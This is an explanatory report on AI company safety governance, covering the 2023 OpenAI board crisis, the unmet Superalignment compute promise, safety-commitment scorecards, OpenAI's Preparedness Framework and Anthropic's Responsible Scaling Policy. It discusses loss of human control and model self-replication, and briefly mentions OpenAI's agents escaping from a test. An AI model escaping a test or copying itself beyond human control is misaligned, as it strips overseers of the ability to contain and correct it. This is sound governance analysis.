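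Toner said no single incident led to Altman's dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" that involved his honesty, candor and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. In a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

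These accounts agree, but they are not independent. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he did not check her stories with the other people involved. Sutskever and Murati have both since founded AI companies. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman attributed the dismissal at trial to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider. The court record does not settle whether he lied, but even by his own account, he probably never wrote to the board about the release of the company's most important product.

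### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members by then: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever testified that he had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He sent his memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

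On the evening of Thursday, November 16, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman told Murati that she would become interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon on Friday and immediately announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati gave Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes' warning. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company hours later, as did the head of research and a handful of other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

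By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Sutskever testified that the directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea, and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

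On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed the letter and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part. He told the court that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

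On Tuesday Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Nadella opposed two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He later testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored those views, according to GeekWire. Altman proposed a board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) noted that Altman had agreed to an internal investigation into his conduct.

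### What made the board's power unusable

The directors kept full legal authority over OpenAI for all five days, and nobody went to court to challenge their right to dismiss Altman. But they could not make employees stay, and they could not run the company without Microsoft, which had committed at least $13 billion and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. Microsoft had delivered only a fraction of that money by then, according to Fortune (2023).

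The employees also had a lot to lose. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares in its profits at a valuation above $80 billion, and SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees' holdings would be worth $10 million or more each. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. In text messages that emerged in the lawsuit, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's stake, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Without Sutskever, that is an average of more than $30 million per employee, although the holdings were surely very unequal.

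Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Employees who stayed under the old board could expect to lose most of this money. They would probably keep it if Altman came back, and they could hope for something comparable if they all moved to Microsoft, so either way their financial interest lay with Altman. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's history for the financial explanation, because a board created to resist investors gave way once the staff could leave together to work for one.

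But this incentive does not prove why employees threatened to resign. They had started doing so before Microsoft made its public offer, and many had other reasons to object. The directors had explained very little. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, although her own screenshots had helped to make their case. She said she wanted Altman to stay because the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Nadella, who also could not get clear answers from the directors, called the affair "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. Sutskever thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

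Sutskever's conduct is also hard to explain by greed. *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that his vested stake was worth about $4 billion when he voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that he was not worried about losing it. But he also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal, so he may not have realized when he voted that he was putting the stake at risk.

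The influence of money had been growing for years before the crisis. When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn, to protect the mission. Microsoft's finance chief observed that the limit was larger than the value of 90% of public companies, and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". The deal also gave Microsoft an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. In February 2021, while negotiating more funding, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". According to Murati's notes from 2022, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her reaching this target was important to keep Microsoft investing. By January 2023 Microsoft's president was projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

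This evidence fits the production pressure explanation better than the amoral calculator one. The emails and testimony show people chasing revenue and protecting their shares, but they don't show anyone deciding that a profit was worth a likely disaster. OpenAI needed money to buy computers, and each investment left it more dependent on people who expected growth. That dependence made a pause harder, whether or not the people involved believed the warnings about AI.

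The "better us than them" argument also played a part. If OpenAI's researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work without a nonprofit board above them. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. She was right in principle, because a charity created to make AI safe may serve that purpose best by closing. The merger talks suggest that the directors took this possibility seriously, but if OpenAI had collapsed that week, its staff would probably have carried on at Microsoft.

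The directors objected to Altman's candor and management and did not publicly call any particular system unsafe, so the crisis did not show whether a board could halt a dangerous model. In March 2024 OpenAI said that WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, had found that the dismissal came from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the inquiry. A board that named a specific danger might have kept more of the staff on its side, but it would still have faced the same share sale and the same offer from Microsoft.

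### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it did not know how to control such a system or stop it from "going rogue". It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

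The team's share of computing power never came close to the promised 20%, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which drew on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. Its allocation came from a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more computing time between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

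The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of the total in the fourth year. OpenAI could therefore have argued in May 2024 that it still had three years to deliver, even though it was already breaking up the team that was supposed to use the computing power. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power later doubled, the full 20% would be a tenth of the new total.

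Sutskever never went back to work after Altman's return, though he did not formally leave until May 14, 2024. Leike resigned the same week and explained why in a series of posts on May 17. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. In his last message to colleagues, which Goldman (2024) reproduced, he urged them to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing". OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

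Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones. OpenAI also said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division so they would not be isolated, according to Aaron Holmes of The Information. This is a reasonable way to organize safety research, but it does not explain why the team had so little computing power while it existed.

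Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. If so, the directors' failed attempt to assert control also weakened safety work. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean OpenAI was never close to keeping its promise.

Either version fits decoupling better than normalization of deviance. OpenAI announced a policy that required no immediate sacrifice, then did not follow it when the team asked for chips that other projects also needed. It never reached 20%, so it could not have slid away from that figure in small steps after a run of uneventful releases. Demand for those chips was intense. In early 2023, ChatGPT was serving 6 million people a day, the most its computers could handle, and OpenAI had turned away 50 million who tried to sign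 up.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Many of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their OpenAI equity. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Those who signed could still lose their equity, potentially worth millions of dollars, if they later criticized OpenAI publicly or even acknowledged that the clause existed.

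After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision for taking back equity and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never used it and that any worried former employee could come to him to have their agreement changed. But the provision could keep people quiet without being enforced, since those who stayed quiet gave OpenAI no reason to use it.

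In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public did not, and had only weak obligations to share it with governments. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signers. The signers asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

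### Structural secrecy or concealment

In Vaughan's account of Challenger, structural secrecy kept warnings from senior officials without anyone trying to hide them. The ChatGPT launch is the clearest candidate for this at OpenAI. Altman says people inside the company saw it as a preview of an existing model, and the part-time directors, who depended on him for information, had no other way to hear about it. Toner's testimony that she was used to being uninformed in this way suggests a lasting gap between the board and the company rather than a single oversight.

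Murati's account of the safety review does not fit structural secrecy, because she described a false statement that Altman made to her directly. Either he was mistaken about what the lawyers had said, or he deceived her. The directors deliberately kept their plans from Altman until the last moment and gave the staff almost no reasons afterwards. Their motive was understandable, but their secrecy helped turn the employees against them.

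The exit agreements were deliberate concealment, because one clause was written to keep departing staff silent and another to keep the first clause secret. If Altman really did not know about them, both kinds of secrecy were at work, since the company's hierarchy also kept its chief executive from learning what it was forcing people to sign. Neither kind was involved inside the company in the shortage of computing power, because senior managers knew what the safety team wanted and refused it. The public did not learn about the refusals until the team had gone.

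Sutskever was a director and also led the team studying the worst dangers, so the board had someone who understood them. But it lacked reliable information about the company's decisions and a way to act on that information that the staff would accept.

### Who leaves and who stays

If employees who worry about risk leave a company at a higher rate than their colleagues, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. For example, if 40 of a company's 100 employees think it is moving too fast, and half of those 40 leave along with a tenth of the other 60, the share who think so falls from 40% to 27% (20 of 74). From outside, this selection effect can look like normalization of deviance, because in both cases the staff as a whole becomes more comfortable with risk. Telling them apart would require following the same employees over time to see whether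 their views changed.

OpenAI lost many of the people most likely to object. Amodei and his colleagues had left to start Anthropic, and Leike joined them there after resigning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team that studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, testified that she left after learning at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving that team too. She saw no other job there that would let her do the work she cared about.

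Some people leave for reasons other than protest. Sutskever testified that he left because he had a new research idea that suited a new company better. A list of departures therefore shows that OpenAI was losing safety expertise, but not how many people left over disagreements. The exit agreements make the reasons harder to judge. They would also have strengthened the selection effect, because employees who stayed were less likely to hear why their former colleagues had gone.

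Altman testified that he would return to OpenAI only if the old directors left and the company appointed a stable board that "would work with me". Campbell worried that the new members lacked the safety experience of the directors they replaced.

### What has changed since

In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. That December, OpenAI announced that it would remove the limit on investors' returns as part of a restructuring, which it completed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, became a minority shareholder in the company it had once controlled, and Microsoft held 27%. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent for the restructuring, which was a condition of a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that the company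 had built AGI. An independent panel now has to make that decision, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides.

An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The foundation still oversees the company's chief executive, but Altman heads both organizations. When Molo asked at the trial whether he could fire himself if he misbehaved, Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so." OpenAI was worth $852 billion by then, about ten times its valuation when the old board dismissed him, so employees and investors would have far more to lose from a second attempt to remove him.

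## Voluntary safety commitments across AI companies, 2023–2026

From 2023 onwards, most large AI companies made public promises about safety, first to the White House and then around an international summit in Seoul. They faced no penalty for breaking them. Researchers have since scored these promises. The scores give some idea of how common decoupling (a lasting gap between formal policy and practice) is in the industry, and whether OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised was an isolated case.

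### Two kinds of decoupling

The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organizations adopt many of their formal structures, such as departments and evaluation procedures, because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them. The structures bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. When they interfere with the work, the organization keeps them on paper and its staff work much as before. Everyone assumes everyone else is acting in good faith, and nobody inspects closely.

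This explanation does not require anyone to be insincere. An executive can announce a safety policy and believe in it, while the teams that would have to slow down never fully put it into practice.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, distinguished two forms of the gap. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its goal. Bromley and Powell thought means-ends decoupling was becoming more common because outside scrutiny had made it harder for organizations to ignore their own policies.

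xAI provided an example of policy-practice decoupling in July 2025. It released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and limits. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out, xAI had promised in its own safety framework to share such results.

Means-ends decoupling is harder to see. A safety framework might require a model that can help make biological weapons to have filters against such requests. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had shown its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a level it had declared acceptable. A company could therefore run every test and install every filter in its framework without knowing whether the result was safe enough. A compliance check would not reveal this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example,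 provided in 2025 for outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they felt that following every procedure meant they had done everything possible for safety.

Some scholars are more hopeful and think a gap between a company's words and its conduct may be an early stage of improvement. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that companies' grand statements about social responsibility, even if partly for show, can change what the companies later do. Once a company has announced an ideal, its employees and critics can quote it back to the company.

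Sociologists call it recoupling when a company closes the gap between what it says and what it does. According to *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026), this usually requires outside pressure, such as regulation or audits, or commitment from senior management. Hypocrisy could therefore be useful, but only if someone can hold the company to its word.

### The White House commitments

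In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises included having experts attack the companies' models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them has a copy of the model.

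*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. A company earned a point for each "yes" supported by its own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 answers and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team discussed the rest.

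The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them, averaging 92%. That figure is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks, but the eight that did make them still averaged 84%.

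The sixteen companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study gives their average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because it scores Palantir at zero in the first and 100% in the second. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. Secrecy may explain part of this, since describing defenses in detail helps thieves. The second-lowest score, 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, is more telling because a reward scheme is of little use unless people know about it. Eight companies showed no evidence of a scheme that covered their AI systems.

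All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues note the market rewards anyway. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority; OpenAI, which ranked first overall, did not. This pattern fits both the financial explanation and decoupling, because companies more reliably kept promises that helped sell a product than promises that gave power to people who might delay it.

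But the scores don't show that the promises caused any of this. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the commitments. The scoring was also generous. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

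### The safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing the most severe risks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the twelve frameworks that existed by late 2025. Six companies that had made the promise, including France's Mistral, had not published one.

The researchers used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing it, and governing the process. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The Emirati company G42 was third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped G42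 write its framework.

Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The order is similar in both columns, but the levels are far apart because the studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised, and applied a lenient standard. Stelling and colleagues assessed how much companies had promised against a strict standard, so a company could fully follow a vague framework and still score 10%. Only the left-hand column measures policy-practice decoupling, and that measure is rough at best.

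A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the difficulty of the standard does not fully explain the low framework scores. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could borrow long-established methods such as internal audits and risk committees from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies did not commit to any internal audit of their AI risk management.

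The companies' plans for reducing risk were weakest on loss of human control, where the median score was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. This may be honest, since nobody knows how to guarantee control of a very capable system, but it means the frameworks offer the least protection against the danger that the companies' leaders talk about most.

The frameworks also contained no figure to compare with the leaders' catastrophe estimates, because no company had stated what probability of a given harm it would accept. xAI came fairly close by naming a scale of harm, more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but it gave no probability. Without a stated probability limit, outsiders cannot tell when a company has exceeded the risk it considers tolerable, and employees may not be able to either.

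Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration over "historical rates", which is much harder to check. xAI said in a February 2025 draft that outside experts would test its safeguards, but dropped this commitment from the final version published that August. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks.

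xAI's revision is the better evidence of decoupling, because the company dropped a rule just as one of its models would have triggered it. However, the thresholds were only in a draft, and a company can simplify a public document while keeping stricter rules internally.

### What public documents leave out

Both studies give a low score to a careful company that publishes little and a high score to a careless one with a well-written policy. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight subjects, so a zero may mean poor disclosure rather than a broken promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with scoring frameworks, and add that their criteria test whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is any good.

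More transparency would help only up to a point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) observes that most outside assessments of AI companies rest on public information, which seldom reveals the exact conditions of a safety test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see confidential records and interview staff, as financial auditors do. They set out four levels of assurance. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they think the top two are not yet feasible.

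*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, 106 of which used interviews. The studies show that practitioners have become more aware of ethical problems and now check for them more routinely, but many still lack the training and organizational support to do this well. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, so they know the industry but also have an interest in how it looks.

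These studies deal mainly with ordinary product ethics, such as fairness, privacy and whether a system can explain its decisions, and contain little about catastrophe. An engineer who cannot get time to test a hiring tool for bias is in a similar position to a researcher who cannot get chips to study loss of control. But the second problem involves far fewer people and far more secrecy, so it is risky to assume that the findings apply to it.

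The study by Smith and colleagues comes closest to addressing who can make a company slow down. They interviewed 25 product managers, who set priorities for software teams, and surveyed 303 more. Engineers and ethics specialists often regard product managers as gatekeepers who can stop a bad release, but the managers saw themselves as upholding standards their superiors had set. They could take small steps on their own, such as reviewing how a product handled private data, but needed the organization's backing for larger ones, such as an audit or a delayed launch. Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed or the organization had clear principles. This is a correlation, and anyone in product management who used generative AI at work could take part, so few participants may have worked at frontier AI companies. Still, the finding matches the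 experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Under the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" must have sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, and OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

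An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or an appointee then decides. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's framework clause by clause to determine what it would prevent. They used a method from design research that grades how strongly an object influences what people do. For instance, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate rules it out. They found that the framework requests some precautions but does not demand any.

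Coggins and colleagues base their argument mainly on the chief executive's powers. The chief executive chooses the advisory group's members, controls its resources, and can reject its advice or decide without it. OpenAI wrote that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board can step in but does not have to, and its attempt to discipline Altman in 2023 failed. Coggins and colleagues also say that Altman helps lead the board's safety committee, though they rely on a 2024 announcement that may be out of date.

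Part of this conclusion would hold for any voluntary policy. Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no company document could require anything. The criticism of the chief executive's powers is stronger, because OpenAI could have written the rules differently, for example by requiring the board's consent before anyone overruled the advisory group. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. It described the new version as clearer than the old one but not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

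The framework also contains a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it set itself three further conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
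- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

This OpenAI policy is close to the "better us than them" argument. The reasoning is that once a reckless developer has made a dangerous capability available, OpenAI's strict safeguards protect the world less but still drive away customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has similarly defended flexible standards, arguing that fixed ones could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

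The least careful company then sets the level of safeguards for the others. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps with cyberattacks and has almost no safeguards. OpenAI could lower its own safeguards to slightly above that level if it judged the added risk to be small. Another company with a similar clause could do the same, and the small added risks would accumulate. Stelling and colleagues found related provisions at Anthropic and at Google DeepMind, which added its version in 2025. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a careful leader behaves in much the same way, cutting safety to stay ahead of a close rival.

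If OpenAI used the clause openly, it would be following its policy, so this would not be decoupling. If it lowered its safeguards and could show that a particular rival forced it to, that would support the strategic explanation. Decoupling or money would become a more likely explanation if OpenAI lowered them without meeting its own conditions.

### The first model rated Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks under its framework. Models at that level can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

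According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put its largest planned training run of a certain kind on hold, along with many smaller jobs that did not meet its new security rules. It also paused other training for two weeks and expanded the automatic monitoring of its models, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. These effects show that the framework was not purely ceremonial, but it was not the only reason for the changes, because OpenAI was also reacting to the escape of its agents from a test in July.

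It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the framework exactly. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. On August 7, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls. It complied if those controls were the required safeguards, but if it was still working out what a Critical model needed, it replaced a full halt with a partial one. OpenAI did not say which in the announcement.

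OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18, when Astra was already suspected of being Critical, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted the large training run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

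The framework slowed OpenAI down by weeks, and OpenAI decided when the delay could end. This is better than the simple form of the decoupling explanation would predict, which is that a company rewrites or ignores a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient. It is also what one would expect from a company that takes the danger seriously but rules out a long halt.

### From promise to law

Some of the promises now have legal force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, which the "Right to Warn" letter called for in 2024.

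New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers, a payments news site. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could address the main weakness of the scoring studies if the auditors see more than the public does.

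These duties mostly concern disclosure and checking, and each company still decides in its own framework what would make it stop. The fines are also small. A million dollars is about a millionth of OpenAI's value in spring 2026, so a company that weighed only the fine against its profits would pay. But a company that cares about its reputation or plans to go public may fear being found in violation more than the fine.

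A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation in California remains legally unclear, and a vague commitment is harder to violate than a precise one. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices the law doesn't require. Anthropic had published a separate compliance document in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. Companies have good practical reasons to keep legal documents separate, but if regulators enforce only those documents, companies will still be able to drop their most demanding promises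 without penalty.

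## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before any other frontier AI company had a safety framework. In it, the company promised that if its safeguards fell behind its models, it would pause training and release until they caught up. It withdrew this promise in February 2026. The case is a good test of normalization and decoupling because Anthropic set the standard itself and dated every revision. Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, also gives an inside account of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

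### The promise and its escape clause

The policy required stricter safeguards if a model had certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 required stronger defenses than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because the models that would need them were several generations away.

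As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels".

The promise always had an exception for rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, describes how the exception widened. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. Under version 2, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

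Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He writes that a long voluntary pause was never a main goal. He wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and come to agree about the risks. METR's original proposal let a company keep scaling if its rivals' scaling was too dangerous and it had exhausted other remedies. But the company would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

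Others understood the promise as much firmer. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the RSP bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. When the commenter complained to them that Anthropic was breaking an earlier assurance not to push AI capabilities forward, many disputed this and said the RSP was the explicit commitment outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it.

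### Smaller revisions, 2024–2025

Anthropic revised the policy three times before it removed the promise. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists what changed.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, loosened several rules. Anthropic now had to test its models thoroughly every six months rather than every three, because the shorter interval had forced staff to run frequent tests instead of better ones. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would now prompt only more testing, where it had previously triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic also dropped a fixed safety margin between current models and the danger thresholds, saying the science was too immature to support a precise figure.

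Other changes in the same version were stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It also required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than just run a set list of tests as before. This shifted the burden of proof to the people who wanted to go ahead, the opposite of the shift at Thiokol the night before the Challenger launch.

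In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs. It also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time its models reached the level below.

The revision of May 14, 2025 looks the most suspicious. Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft added little. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is what decoupling predicts. Karnofsky says some people had believed ASL-3 would protect against such employees, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available.

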